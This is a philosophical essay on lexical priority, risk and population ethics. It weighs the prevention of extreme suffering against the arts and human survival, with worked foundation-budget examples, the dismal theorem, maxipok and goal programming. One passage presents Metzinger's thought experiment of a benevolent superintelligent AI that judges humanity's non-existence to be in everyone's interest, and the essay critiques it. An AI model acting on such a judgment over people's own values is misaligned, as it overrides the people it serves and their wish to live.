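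Lee-Stronach proposed ignoring a possibility only if it is unlikely compared with the most likely one. Smith replies that the result still depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. He would instead ignore outcomes that are sufficiently *abnormal*, meaning that they would need special explanation if they happened. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a working car would need one, such as failed brakes. Drawing a poisoned pill at random would not, because each pill was as likely as any other. So the friend may have painkillers from the pharmacy but not a pill from the pile, even if the chances of death are the same. Smith wants to show that decision theory can represent lexical priority, and doesn't claim that anything really has it.

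Smith's approach gives up the idea that equal probabilities of the same harm deserve equal attention. Many people may accept this for one drive, but it causes problems over many drives. Under Smith's rules, the event that at least one of several things happens is exactly as abnormal as the least abnormal of them. So if a fatal crash is abnormal enough to ignore on each drive, it is also abnormal enough to ignore across a billion drives, even though about ten people would die. If Smith instead says that a crash somewhere among the billion is normal, his rules imply that a crash on at least one particular drive is normal too. If the drives are all alike, nobody may then ignore the risk on any of them, so the friend is left with the headache.

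### Limiting the lesser goods

Lexical priority is possible without infinite numbers or a stated limit if the total value of the lesser goods has a maximum. In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend absolutism using ordinary expected utility theory, which ranks acts by the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In Smith's illustration of their strategy, each additional headache counts for less, like the repeated pains in one reply to the sequence argument, and the total never becomes as bad as a death.

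The foundation could do the same by capping the total value of schools and the arts at 100, as in the earlier model, and counting one case of agony as −10,000. Any chance of agony above 1%, up to and including certainty, would then outweigh everything schools and the arts could offer. A 0.5% chance would count as −50, so a school worth 60 would justify it, and a one-in-a-billion chance would count for almost nothing. The priority weakens as the probability falls, so the foundation doesn't need a separate rule for setting it aside when risks are tiny.

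This also avoids the contradiction about combining acts. Suppose a second school would carry the same 0.5% risk. Since the first school has brought the total to 60, the second might add only 24, which is less than the 50 needed to justify it. The trustees should build only one. This is consistent with Huemer's principle, because each school is worth building only if the other is not built. The schools are like the red and blue wires, except that here the value of the second school changes.

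The trustees would have to accept that a child's education matters less because other children already have theirs. Smith objects to the strategy because it values different people's well-being differently. The strategy would also make a prosperous town very cautious. Once schools and the arts had reached 99, no further benefit from them could justify a risk of agony above one in 10,000, even if a million new children needed places. Like Knutsson's ceiling on happiness, the limit gives agony no special status. If the maximum were raised to 20,000, enough art could outweigh agony that was certain to occur.

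### Giving agony a finite weight

Huemer's own solution is to give up lexical priority. If the certainty of causing a harm is a reason of weight *W* against an act, a probability *p* of causing it is a reason of weight *p* × *W*. Suppose a case of agony counts as −1 million. A 4% risk then counts as −40,000 and two such risks count as −80,000, with no sudden jump at 5%. The one-in-a-billion risk from the school counts as −0.001. Huemer stresses that people can still think rights and justice are so important that only extreme circumstances could outweigh them.

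But enough good plays could then justify a case of agony that is certain to happen. Believers in lexical priority deny this, so accepting Huemer's solution would mean giving up their view. They might instead let the benefit needed to justify a risk rise without limit as the risk approaches 5%, much as some defenders do for suffering near the severity threshold. But two 4% risks would still combine into a risk above 5%, which no benefit could justify.

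In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar sets out two beliefs that make a compromise attractive. Many people think that saving a life matters more than preventing any number of headaches. They also think that a small enough risk of death is worth taking in a single choice. Anyone who takes enough such risks will almost certainly cause a death eventually, so people who hold both beliefs need to explain why this does not change their minds.

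### Utilitarians and tiny probabilities

Expected-value utilitarians, who weight total well-being by its probability, also let tiny chances decide when the stakes are large enough. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls this fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call such views "reckless" and note that the best-supported versions of utilitarianism are reckless about creating good lives. They also argue that "timid" views, which avoid this, have other implausible implications. So it would be unfair to reject lexical priority merely because a small probability can override a sure benefit.

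A tiny chance of suffering can rule out a plan on both utilitarian and lexical views, but on lexical views far less suffering has to be at stake. Suppose a utilitarian values a school at 1,000 units and a year of agony at −1,000. She counts a one-in-a-billion chance of a year of agony as a loss of a millionth of a unit, so she builds the school. The same chance would stop her only if the agony lasted more than a billion years. A trustee who ranks plans lexically by expected suffering would have to reject the school even if the agony lasted one second.

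The same trustee is also as reckless as the utilitarian when she compares one amount of agony with another. She would give up certainly preventing nine years of it for a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing ten billion years, because that chance prevents ten years in expectation. She would make this choice with or without lexical priority.

The difference also affects how the two would spend their time. A utilitarian can ignore a one-in-a-billion difference in the risk of a van crash, since even a perfect estimate would be very unlikely to change her decision about the school. The lexical trustee needs to know at least whether the school raises or lowers the risk, because her decision depends only on that.

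## Survival and suffering as rival insatiable goals

Trustees who put preventing extreme suffering first have to care about a one-in-a-billion chance of a van crash. Those who put human survival first care about equally small changes in probability, because they multiply each change by the value of everything extinction would end.

### Multiplying a small chance by a large stake

A grant that makes extinction less likely is worth

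gain = stake × change in the probability of survival,

where the stake is how much better it would be for humanity to survive than to go extinct. In the earlier example, with a 16% risk of extinction this century that every $10 million halves, the gain can never exceed 16% of the stake, but the stake itself can be any size.

Suppose the trustees have $100 million, and every million they spend on preventing suffering adds 1 unit of value. If the stake is 100 units, the first million spent on survival lowers the risk by about 1.07 percentage points and so adds 1.07 units. The second adds slightly less than 1, so the trustees spend little more than that first million on survival. If the stake is 100,000 units, the first million adds about 1,070 units and the hundredth still adds 1.1, so they spend the whole $100 million on survival, although neither the risk nor the cost of reducing it has changed.

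A foundation with $1 billion would still spend only about $101 million on survival. On this curve, making the stake a thousand times larger adds about $100 million to the amount that should go to survival. Survival would take up every possible budget only if its stake were infinite or it had lexical priority.

If the trustees lower their estimate of the risk in later centuries, the stake in surviving this one might rise a thousandfold. If every later century also carries a 16% risk, people who survive this one can expect about five more centuries. If the later risk is a thousandth of that, they can expect about 6,250. So the safer the trustees think later centuries will be, the more they should spend on surviving this one.

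The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. For that to be true, at least 10¹⁶ lives must be at stake. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that the stakes could be immense even if the risk never falls close to zero. But if the risk were 16% in every century, most of that value would have to come from a few very populous centuries or from a small chance that humanity lasts much longer.

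### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman looked for the point at which spending against catastrophe should stop, and found conditions under which there isn't one. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people should give up today for one extra unit of consumption that they are sure to have in the future. According to his "dismal theorem", the answer has no limit if three things are true:

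- An extra unit is worth more to people the poorer they are, and its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. With Weitzman's usual figure for risk aversion, 2, it is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has lost 99%.
- Nobody knows in advance of any limit to the damage.
- Nobody knows how widely outcomes vary, so people have to estimate this from a finite number of observations.

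If people knew how widely outcomes varied, and outcomes followed a bell curve, extreme losses would become rare so quickly that the expected value of an extra unit would be finite. Because people have to estimate the spread, they should use a curve with "fat tails", on which extreme losses are more likely. As losses get worse on this curve, the value of an extra unit rises faster than the probability of the loss falls, so the expected value is infinite. More observations make the tails thinner, but no finite number of them makes the expected value finite.

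Weitzman got a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation dies as a starving person would. This minimum depends on what he called a "VSL-like parameter", after the value of a statistical life, which economists use to compare money with small risks of death. The parameter measures how much consumption people would give up for a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe. A higher value implies a lower minimum.

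If the parameter is 1,000, risk aversion is 2, and present consumption is 1, the value of consuming *c* is 1,001 − 1/*c*. Catastrophe has a value of 0. Life today is worth 1,000, and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe lowers its expected value to 995. A society that paid to remove the risk would be no worse off unless its consumption fell below a sixth of its present level, since 1,001 − 6 = 995. It should therefore be willing to pay up to five-sixths of its consumption, or 83%, the figure Weitzman gives. With a parameter of 100, the figure is 33%, and with 10,000 it is 98%.

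Weitzman thought 100 was roughly right for one person's life and that the figure for civilisation was presumably much higher. The floor therefore removes the infinity, but, as he admitted, the answer still depends mostly on a number nobody knows. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

William Nordhaus, another economist who works on climate change, made several objections. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he first rejected the assumption about consumption near zero. If humanity could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion, that assumption implies that it should pay even if the chance of a collision were only 10⁻²⁰. The same difficulty arises when a doctor treats a death as infinitely bad.

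Nordhaus also doubted that the tails are fat enough. In his simplified model, the answer is infinite only if risk aversion is at least 1 more than a number measuring how quickly extreme losses become rare. He estimated this number from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, getting about 4.2 for disasters in general and 2.4 for the very worst. If the number is 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, twice Weitzman's figure.

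These data are inconclusive. Nordhaus applied the fat tail to consumption itself, whereas Weitzman applied it to the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-total ruin much more likely. Also, a country whose economy collapses can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, but after a global catastrophe there would be nobody outside to help.

Nordhaus's best objection is that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, their badness would be no reason to spend money trying to stop them. The trustees' formula implies the same, because a grant that doesn't change the probability of survival gains nothing, however large the stake.

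In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff later tested the theorem statistically, using estimates of the damage done by carbon emissions. Results from two of three widely used climate-economy models did not support the theorem. Results from the third supported it when the distant future had nearly full weight, and a pooled analysis of published estimates could not rule it out.

### Maxipok

Bostrom turned the priority of survival into a rule called maxipok. Under this rule, people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophes include extinction and anything else that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, such as an unending global tyranny.

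Bostrom thought that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for some utilitarians. But he called maxipok at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", in a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on *Against Maxipok*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. So trustees could follow maxipok most of the time and still make an exception for the theatre, which strict lexical priority would not allow.

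Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that maxipok can give bad advice even to people who care most about the distant future. It divides the gain from any action into two parts:

gain = (change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (value of the future as it stands) + (new chance of avoiding it) × (change in the future's value).

Maxipok ranks options only by the probability of survival. Suppose a world government would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the whole future 5% worse by locking in authoritarian control. If the future is worth 100, the government adds 1 by making survival more likely and subtracts 5 by making the future worse, but maxipok still favors it.

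The formula also implies that a larger stake isn't by itself a reason to prioritise survival over improving the future. If humanity has an 84% chance of surviving, removing all the risk would raise the expected value of the future by 19%. Making the future 20% better would raise it slightly more, whether that future is worth a thousand units or a billion.

Maxipok would be sound if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or almost perfect, and nobody could change that. Bostrom suggested that civilisations above a certain standard might drift towards the best future. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. Different groups might also divide up space, with only some using their share well.

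One reader of *Against Maxipok* objected that a rule of thumb like maxipok can't be false, only less useful than another rule, and that the paper hadn't shown that people would do better by following its alternatives. The reader also suspected that most ways of making the wrong values permanent would eliminate over 90% of the future's value and therefore count as existential catastrophes. That would make maxipok more plausible but less distinctive, because "survival" would then include much of what its critics want to fund. Another reader thought the United States, China and Russia could more easily agree not to end the world than agree on which values to make permanent.

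A bigger problem arises if the value of good futures has a ceiling but the badness of suffering has none, as in the theory that Parfit examined. Forethought estimates that about 10²² star systems are within humanity's reach. If a utopia in our own solar system is close to the ceiling, a future that used all of them to produce suffering would be over 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Survival would then have a negative expected value if the chance of such a future were more than about one in 10²². The stake in the trustees' formula would be negative, and each successful safeguard would make things worse in expectation.

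A commenter on the post replied that vast numbers of people are unlikely to endure lives worse than death, because they could choose to die. The commenter made an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat. Animals and prisoners would be exceptions too. It is also difficult to be sure that anything has a probability below one in 10²².

### Putting one goal ahead of the other

If both goals are insatiable and one comes lexically first, the other never affects a decision unless there is a tie. Suppose for now that neither goal affects the other, and that the trustees have $500 million. If they spend it all on preventing extreme suffering, the last $10 million prevents less than four days of it, based on the earlier curve. Spending that $10 million on survival instead would cut the risk of extinction from 16% to 8%. If suffering comes first, the trustees must still spend it on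 preventing suffering.

Putting survival first is just as extreme. The last $10 million then lowers the risk of extinction by about one in 7 quadrillion, even though the same money could have prevented 181 years of agony. The trustees' whole policy depends on which goal they rank first, even if they find the two almost equally important. Under a weighted sum with moderate weights, each goal would get its first $10 million.

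But extinction would also end all human suffering, so trustees who put suffering first might have no reason to pay for survival, and even a reason to oppose it.

### The world destruction argument

This was Smart's objection when he named negative utilitarianism. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. According to negative utilitarianism, the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering.
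2. If the ruler doesn't use the weapon, people will suffer at least a little before they die.
3. If he does use it, nobody will suffer again.
4. So he has a duty to use it.
5. That would plainly be wrong, so negative utilitarianism is false.

A severity threshold doesn't avoid the conclusion. In the trustees' pairs, an empty world scores (0, 0) and a future with a single hour of extreme suffering scores (1, *w*), so the empty world ranks higher however large *w* is. The weak form of negative utilitarianism can avoid the conclusion, but only if the future contains enough happiness.

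Knutsson calls the world destruction argument the most common argument against negative utilitarianism, and thinks it gives nobody a good reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. Suppose someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with happier beings. If humanity's future would contain 100 units of well-being and the replacements' future 101, a traditional utilitarian would have a duty to kill and replace everyone. Some prioritarians would have a similar duty. Knutsson argues that this replacement argument is about as damaging to these views as the world destruction argument is to negative utilitarianism.

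A utilitarian could answer that her duty arises only if better replacements are possible, whereas the ruler's duty arises wherever there is any suffering. This makes her problem rarer, but it does not seem to make the killing less wrong, so Knutsson's reply is a good one against a utilitarian critic. A critic who thinks people have a right not to be killed can reject both theories.

Someone who gives suffering priority can also believe in that right. She can think an empty world would be better and still think it wrong to kill anyone to bring it about. This answers Smart but gives little support to survival as a goal, because a ban on killing wouldn't require the trustees to pay for stopping an asteroid. If the asteroid would kill everyone painlessly, and suffering were the only thing their ranking counted, they would still prefer the outcome in which it hit. They would have a reason to stop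 it only if they also had a duty to rescue people, or counted survival as a good that suffering does not always outrank.

Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, changes the theory of value instead. His revised negative utilitarianism aims to reduce the frustration of the need not to suffer and the need not to have one's autonomy diminished. If reducing some people's frustration would increase other people's, the theory yields no immediate verdict, and a fuller ethical analysis is needed. Killing people who want to live would clearly frustrate their need for autonomy, so the ruler no longer has a straightforward duty to use the weapon. But large public decisions nearly always frustrate somebody, so many of them may also need the fuller analysis.

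There are also practical reasons not to act on Smart's conclusion. Anyone who tried to destroy the world would almost certainly fail, and would probably cause terrible suffering in the attempt. Even openly wishing for extinction would alienate the people whose help is needed to reduce suffering, since nearly all of them want humanity to continue. Leighton's xNU+ explicitly respects their desire for humanity to continue. These are strong reasons for real people to cooperate, but they don't settle what Smart's ruler should do, because he is certain to succeed.

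### Is the wish to exist a bias?

Smart's argument depends on people being sure that destroying the world would be wrong, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has questioned where such certainty comes from. His *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* imagines a superintelligent AI that wants what is best for people and understands ethics better than they do. The AI decides that minimising suffering matters most. It also knows that no being can suffer from its own non-existence, so it concludes that non-existence is in the interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. In this scenario, people can't see this because evolution has given them an "existence bias". A German version (Metzinger, 2017) connects this bias with what Buddhist philosophers called the thirst for existence.

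Evolution probably explains much of both the wish to go on living and the fear of pain, since animals lacking either left fewer descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits the wish to live, it should also cast doubt on the conviction that pain matters more than anything else.

Forethought argues that evolution selected more strongly for terrible pain than for rapturous joy, because an animal can lose its whole chance of reproducing in minutes, but nothing that happens in a few minutes can improve that chance by nearly as much. Other kinds of beings might be capable of joys as great as the worst human suffering, so someone who infers from human experience that suffering always outweighs happiness may also be biased.

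The step from "nobody suffers from not existing" to "not existing is in everyone's interest" is also doubtful. A woman who dies painlessly at twenty doesn't suffer from being dead, but she may have missed sixty good years. The step works only if suffering is all that counts, and someone who believes that has already accepted most of the conclusion.

It is also unclear why the wish to exist is a mistake rather than one of the things people value. Gloor's *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* describes the AI as a helper that might come to understand people's values more deeply than they do. Such a helper would have to explain why it had dismissed one of their most widely shared values as an error. It might have a good explanation for a man who hates his life and goes on only out of fear, but it would need a different one for someone who loves her life and wants more of it.

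Metzinger's suspicion is still reasonable when people estimate how good the future will be, because they have a motive to be optimistic. In *Discussion Thread*, an online debate about existential risk, one participant noted that most people already have a strong drive to perpetuate humanity, and concluded that altruists should concentrate on preventing a future full of suffering. But the suspicion gives less support to Smart's ruler. People also think it wrong to kill a stranger whose death would make no difference to their own survival or to humanity's, so the belief that killing is wrong doesn't come only from wanting to exist.

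### Ranking one goal as a means to the other

Trustees who put suffering first could still pay for human survival if it reduced suffering. Humans are the only animals that make anaesthetics, and their descendants might one day relieve the suffering of wild animals. But they might also build larger factory farms or spread suffering to other planets.

Suppose the trustees think that if humanity survives, there is a 50.1% chance it will prevent 10 billion years of agony that would otherwise occur, and a 49.9% chance it will cause 10 billion more. Survival would then prevent an expected 20 million years of agony. The first $10 million spent on survival raises its probability by 8 percentage points, which prevents an expected 1.6 million years of agony, far more than the 1,000 years the trustees could prevent in their own region.

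If they swap the two probabilities, the same grant causes an expected 1.6 million years of agony, and they should refuse to make it even if someone else offered to pay. Changing a guess about the distant future by a fifth of a percentage point turns survival from their best project into one they should oppose. This ranking gives survival no weight of its own, so the reversal requires no change of weights.

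The trustees would act less erratically if they put survival first and treated the relief of suffering as a means to it. Despair and poor health probably make wars and epidemics somewhat more likely, so the trustees would have a reason to fund clinics. But morphine for a dying patient does almost nothing to prevent extinction, so they would rarely pay for it.

In both cases the trustees have only one ultimate goal, and the mixture lasts only as long as the facts support it. Trustees who care about both survival and reducing suffering for their own sake can begin with projects that serve both, such as preventing wars or stopping a cruel regime from becoming permanent. When those run out, they need an exchange rate between a year of agony and a small change in the chance of survival. They should also decide what survival is worth apart from its effects on suffering. Otherwise, a weighted sum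 would count those effects twice, once under each goal.

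## Ways to limit what the first goal may take

Trustees who want to keep the relief of extreme suffering as their first priority without closing the theatre can limit how much they spend on that goal. They could decide how much relief is enough, give less weight to further progress, or set a separate budget for each goal. They could also limit what anyone may do, or must give up, for that goal.

### Deciding how much is enough

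Planners with several goals often use goal programming, which *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes as one of the oldest and most widely used methods in its field. The planner sets a target for each goal and looks for the plan that falls least short of the targets. She can minimise the weighted sum of the shortfalls, minimise the largest shortfall, or deal with the goals in order of priority.

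Thresholded lexicographic ordering uses the last version to rank options. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) give every goal except the last a threshold, and count any result above the threshold as equal to it. With two goals and a threshold *t* on the first, (*a*, *b*) beats (*c*, *d*) if min(*a*, *t*) is greater than min(*c*, *t*), or if these are equal and *b* is greater than *d*.

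Suppose the first number is the percentage of the region's extreme suffering that a plan prevents, the second is the plan's value for schools and the arts, and the threshold *t* is 80. Strict lexical order ranks (95, 10) above (80, 50) because 95 is more than 80. The thresholded order counts both first numbers as 80, so it ranks (80, 50) higher because 50 is more than 10. But it ranks (79, 500) below both, because no gain for schools and the arts can make up for falling one percentage point short of the threshold.

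On the earlier curve, the trustees could prevent 80% of the suffering for about $80 million, which would leave $420 million of their $500 million for other things. Preventing 99% would cost $230 million, and 99.9% would cost $345 million. Strict lexical order would leave nothing for the theatre. Ogunleye and colleagues describe the strict method as a procedure that halts if the first goal has no maximum, so the planner never gets to the second.

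McCarl and Spreen (1997), in *Multi-Objective Programming*, show how a target releases resources. A chair factory wants, in this order:

1. a profit of at least $9,000
2. at least 30 hours of idle labour
3. at least 25 hours of idle lathe time
4. a profit of at least $9,500.

The planner gets as close as possible to the first target, then to the second, and so on, without letting any earlier shortfall grow. Once the plan meets the labour target, profit is $9,482. She then gives up $482 of it to free more lathe time, because only the first $9,000 has priority. The plan still misses the lathe target by about four hours, so she can do nothing for the last target, and profit stays at $9,000.

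So targets do not guarantee that the goals at the end of the list will affect the result. Amador and Romero (1989) examined 20 published cases and found that almost 26% of the priority levels had no effect. Ogryczak (2001), in *On goal programming formulations of the reference point method*, explains that later goals become redundant whenever an earlier one leaves the planner with only one best plan.

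### Just below and just above the threshold

With a threshold of 80%, preventing the year of agony that takes the total from 79.9% to 80% outranks every school in the region, but preventing the next year of agony counts for less than a slightly more comfortable theatre seat. This jump differs from the one at a severity threshold because the two years of agony can be equally intense.

The thresholded order may also give too little to the relief of suffering, because it puts no limit on the last goal. If schools and the arts could always use a little more money, the trustees would spend the whole $420 million on them and leave 200 years of agony unrelieved. The trustees could prevent this by setting a target for the arts too and then returning to suffering, as the factory returned to profit.

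The rule also ranks (80, 50) and (95, 50) equally, so it gives the trustees no reason to prevent another 150 years of agony even when the schools would lose nothing. Goal programming has the same flaw. *The Efficacy of Utility Functions for Multicriteria Hospital Case-Mix Planning* (2023) points out that when a hospital's goals are achievable, the method gives planners no incentive to do better, and suggests a follow-up stage to look for improvements.

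Ogryczak's repair is to keep optimising after reaching the targets. In one version, the planner first makes the shortfalls as small as possible and then maximises a weighted total of whatever exceeds the targets. The trustees would first meet their 80% target and then divide the rest of the money using weights. They would still need an exchange rate between agony and art, but they would use it only after preventing most of the agony. Knight's weaker sufficientarian view also uses weights below the threshold.

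It is hard to say why *t* should be 80 rather than 90. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which discusses thresholds as a way to make software follow norms, admits that the choice "may be somewhat arbitrary". McCarl and Spreen add that targets may depend on resources, since someone with more resources can more easily meet an income target. If the trustees raise *t* every time they get richer, they may never fund the theatre. McCarl and Spreen prefer weights, because they think people trade goals off at the margin.

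The threshold also fails to protect the theatre when it is set higher than the trustees can reach. With $100 million, they can prevent at most 86% of the suffering, so they can't meet a threshold of 99%. The selection rule in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* then picks whichever option does best on the first goal, as strict lexical priority would, so the theatre gets nothing.

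Some researchers use slack instead of a fixed threshold. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a threshold requires a traveller to arrive within 30 minutes, while slack lets her take up to 20% longer than the fastest possible trip. If the trustees allow themselves one percentage point less than the best they could do, they free about $3.6 million from a budget of $100 million and $270 million from a budget of $500 million. The theatre then gets something even from the smaller budget, but the trustees always leave some agony they could have prevented.

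When outcomes are uncertain, the trustees also have to decide whether the threshold applies to the average outcome or to each possible outcome. Suppose one plan is certain to prevent 79% of the suffering, and another has equal chances of preventing 60% and 100%. The second plan prevents 80% on average, so it reaches the threshold and the trustees choose it. But if they count the 100% as 80% before taking the average, the second plan's average is only 70%, and they choose the first. Tercan and Prabhu's definition applies the threshold to the average, so a gamble with a good enough best case can pass even if it often ends far below the threshold.

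### Teaching a program to stop at enough

Programmers who try to train software to follow these rankings have found thresholds harder to handle than strict priority. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) proved in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that their learning methods converge on the best behaviour under a strict lexical order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that strict lexical problems, like ordinary ones, have a fixed rule that depends only on the present situation and is best wherever the program starts.

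Tercan and Prabhu use a maze to show how a popular method for learning thresholded rankings can fail. The program's first goal is to reach the exit, and its second is to avoid squares that carry a penalty. The program earns a reward only at the exit, and the threshold equals that reward.

Programmers usually make later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward for reaching the exit is 1 and each extra move reduces its value by 10%. The exit is then worth 0.9 when it is two moves away and 0.81 when it is three moves away, so the program is below its threshold until the last move. Until then it pursues only the first goal and ignores the penalties. If later rewards count in full, every move is worth 1 because the program could still reach the exit afterwards, so it never has a reason to go there.

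Trustees could make both mistakes. If they count relief they have planned for next year at less than its full value, they may never regard their target as met. If they count it in full, they can fund the theatre this year because they could still meet the target next year, and repeat this reasoning every year. A deadline for each target would prevent both mistakes.

Tercan and Prabhu propose a method that improves the first unmet goal while trying not to worsen any earlier one. In ten training runs on each of two mazes, it learned behaviour that succeeded 90% of the time in seven runs on one maze and four on the other. *LPPG-RL* (2025) objects that programmers have to fit this method's thresholds to the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. These are problems with learning methods, so they do not make thresholded rankings incoherent.

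### Counting further gains for less

The trustees could also give each further gain less weight than the last, instead of ignoring everything above a threshold. In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Stroppa does this for gains to individual people, to avoid the conclusion that, for any population, a single being with enough welfare would be better. Such a being resembles Nozick's utility monster, except that it exists alone, so nobody has to suffer for it.

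On Stroppa's view, asymptotic prioritarianism, a gain always matters, but the total importance of one person's welfare approaches a limit. Suppose a person with welfare *w* contributes

*v*(*w*) = 100*w*/(100 + *w*)

to the value of the outcome. Someone at 100 contributes 50, someone at 10,000 contributes about 99, and nobody can contribute more than 100. A few flourishing people can therefore outweigh any monster.

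Stroppa admits a drawback, which he calls absolute priority. Raising someone from 10 to 12 adds about 1.6 to the total. Benefiting someone at 10,000 always adds less than 1, even if it makes her a billion times better off. So a small benefit to the first person outranks any benefit to the second.

Stroppa thinks other prioritarians are already close to accepting this. Suppose they agree that giving someone 100 units is better than giving 101 to a person far enough above her. They should also agree that giving the second person 101 units is better than giving about 102 to a third further above, and so on. After 463 such steps, 100 units for the first person outweigh 10,000 units for someone very well off, and more steps would make the ratio arbitrarily large. On an ordinary prioritarian view without a limit, though, a large enough benefit to any given rich person could still outweigh the first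 person's 100 units. Stroppa rules that out, and he thinks doing so is worthwhile because it avoids the monster.

If the trustees add up *v* across people, they make the Repugnant Conclusion easier to reach. Just over 100 people at level 1 would then be better than one person at level 10,000, whereas a plain sum of welfare would require more than 10,000 people. Stroppa suggests avoiding this by combining his view with others, such as the view that a life adds value only if it reaches a certain quality.

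Stroppa's limit barely helps the theatre. It stops one person from absorbing everything, but each new patient has her own curve, so relieving the millionth patient matters as much as relieving the first. To limit the whole goal, the trustees would need to accept a ceiling on how bad everyone's agony can be in total. Parfit's two hells show how hard such a ceiling is to accept.

### Why a ceiling is not enough

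Other writers limit welfare itself instead of its importance, so that no being, not even a monster, can have more than a certain amount. Economists often assume such a limit because it avoids paradoxes about gambles whose payoffs have no upper limit. Stroppa thinks population ethics should not simply assume it, because the subject covers every possible population. He is also not persuaded by arguments that there is a limit to how good a life can be.

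In *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, Barta (2024) argues that a finite mind could not hold infinite utility. But he also describes a monster whose utility approaches a limit without reaching it, and he finds this monster acceptable. Although it would always benefit from more goods, everyone else can still come close to their own best level if goods go where they do the most good.

Preventing the region's suffering also has a ceiling, at 100%, but under strict lexical priority every dollar still goes to it. The goal would be satiable only if its value stopped rising at some attainable point. Stroppa mentions value curves that suddenly become flat, but rejects them because they bring back a sharp threshold.

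With a weighted sum, the theatre may get money as long as the marginal value of preventing suffering falls far enough. Suppose the trustees count a year of agony prevented as 100 points, which makes it worth as much as schools and the arts at their very best. At first, spending another $1 million on preventing suffering adds about 2,000 points, while spending it on the arts adds less than 10. The trustees should spend about $265 million on preventing suffering before they give the arts anything. After that, they should give the arts a sixth of each additional dollar.

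With $500 million, the arts would therefore get about $39 million and reach 98% of their greatest possible value, but there would be about 20 more days of agony. If the trustees raised the weight on suffering by a tenth, less than $1 million would move from the arts to reducing suffering. With $100 million, however, the theatre would still close.

The ceiling is not needed for this result, since two logarithmic goals, which have no ceiling, also share a budget. Relying on falling marginal value also lets the trustees still hold that every patient's agony is equally bad, whereas a ceiling on the badness of agony would make later patients count for less.

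### Separate budgets

Trustees who distrust any common scale can give each goal its own budget. Suppose they spend $50 million on reducing suffering and $50 million on the arts. If each million adds 10 points when spent on reducing suffering and 1 point when spent on the arts, the foundation achieves 500 + 50 = 550 points. Spending everything on reducing suffering would achieve 1,000. The foundation therefore achieves 450 points less with separate budgets, and this loss recurs every year unless the marginal values move closer together.

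Someone who rejects the common scale will reply that the 450 points are meaningless. She can still say what relief the arts budget's $50 million would have bought.

Managers of separate budgets can recover some losses by trading, provided each gets something back. Suppose that an epidemic makes it unusually cheap to prevent suffering this year, and that a fine building for a theatre will come up for sale next year. Each manager has $50 million a year, and a million dollars achieves the following:

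| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering: years of agony prevented | 2 | 1 |
| Arts: points of value | 1 | 3 |

Without trade, the suffering manager prevents 100 + 50 = 150 years of agony, and the arts manager gains 50 + 150 = 200 points. If the arts manager lends her whole budget this year and gets $50 million back next year, the suffering manager prevents 200 years of agony and the arts manager gains 300 points. Both do better by their own standards, and they need no exchange rate between agony and art.

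The suffering manager has a reason to default, because by next year she will already have benefited from the loan, and her $50 million could still prevent 50 years of agony. If she gives suffering lexical priority and has no separate duty to keep promises, she will repay only if a rule she can't break forces her to, or if she hopes for future loans. The arts manager would be wise to get the agreement written into the foundation's charter.

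Trade also helps when one goal has more money than it can use. Suppose the arts get a fixed tenth of the budget but can use only $10 million. If the foundation has $1 billion, the arts get $100 million, and the arts manager can give away $90 million without harming the arts. But trade cannot recover the 450 points in the first example, because the arts manager would be giving up money she could use and getting nothing in return.

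Fixed shares may also be a sensible precaution against mistakes. Trustees who could predict marginal values accurately would spread their money without fixed shares once the best opportunities ran out. But if trustees tend to overestimate whichever goal has the most dramatic numbers, a fixed share limits how much money they misdirect. A small foundation might, for the same reason, put all its money into one neglected goal to make society's overall spending more balanced.

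### When the trustees are unsure which view is right

Fixed shares are also a way to handle moral uncertainty. Suppose the trustees are 99% confident that relieving suffering and supporting the arts deserve equal weight, and 1% confident that suffering deserves a million times as much. If they average the weights according to their confidence in each view, suffering gets about 10,000 times the weight of the arts, so a view they think is 99% likely to be false determines nearly the whole allocation. This is an example of maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying each theory's evaluation of an act by the probability that the theory is true, then adding the results. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises the method for such results and proposes alternatives.

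Worldview diversification instead gives each view a share of the money that roughly matches its credibility. The view that the trustees think is 1% likely would get $1 million out of $100 million. The trustees could spend all of that on reducing agony, but the view wouldn't affect how they spend the rest. If the unlikely view is true, they will have misspent most of the other $99 million.

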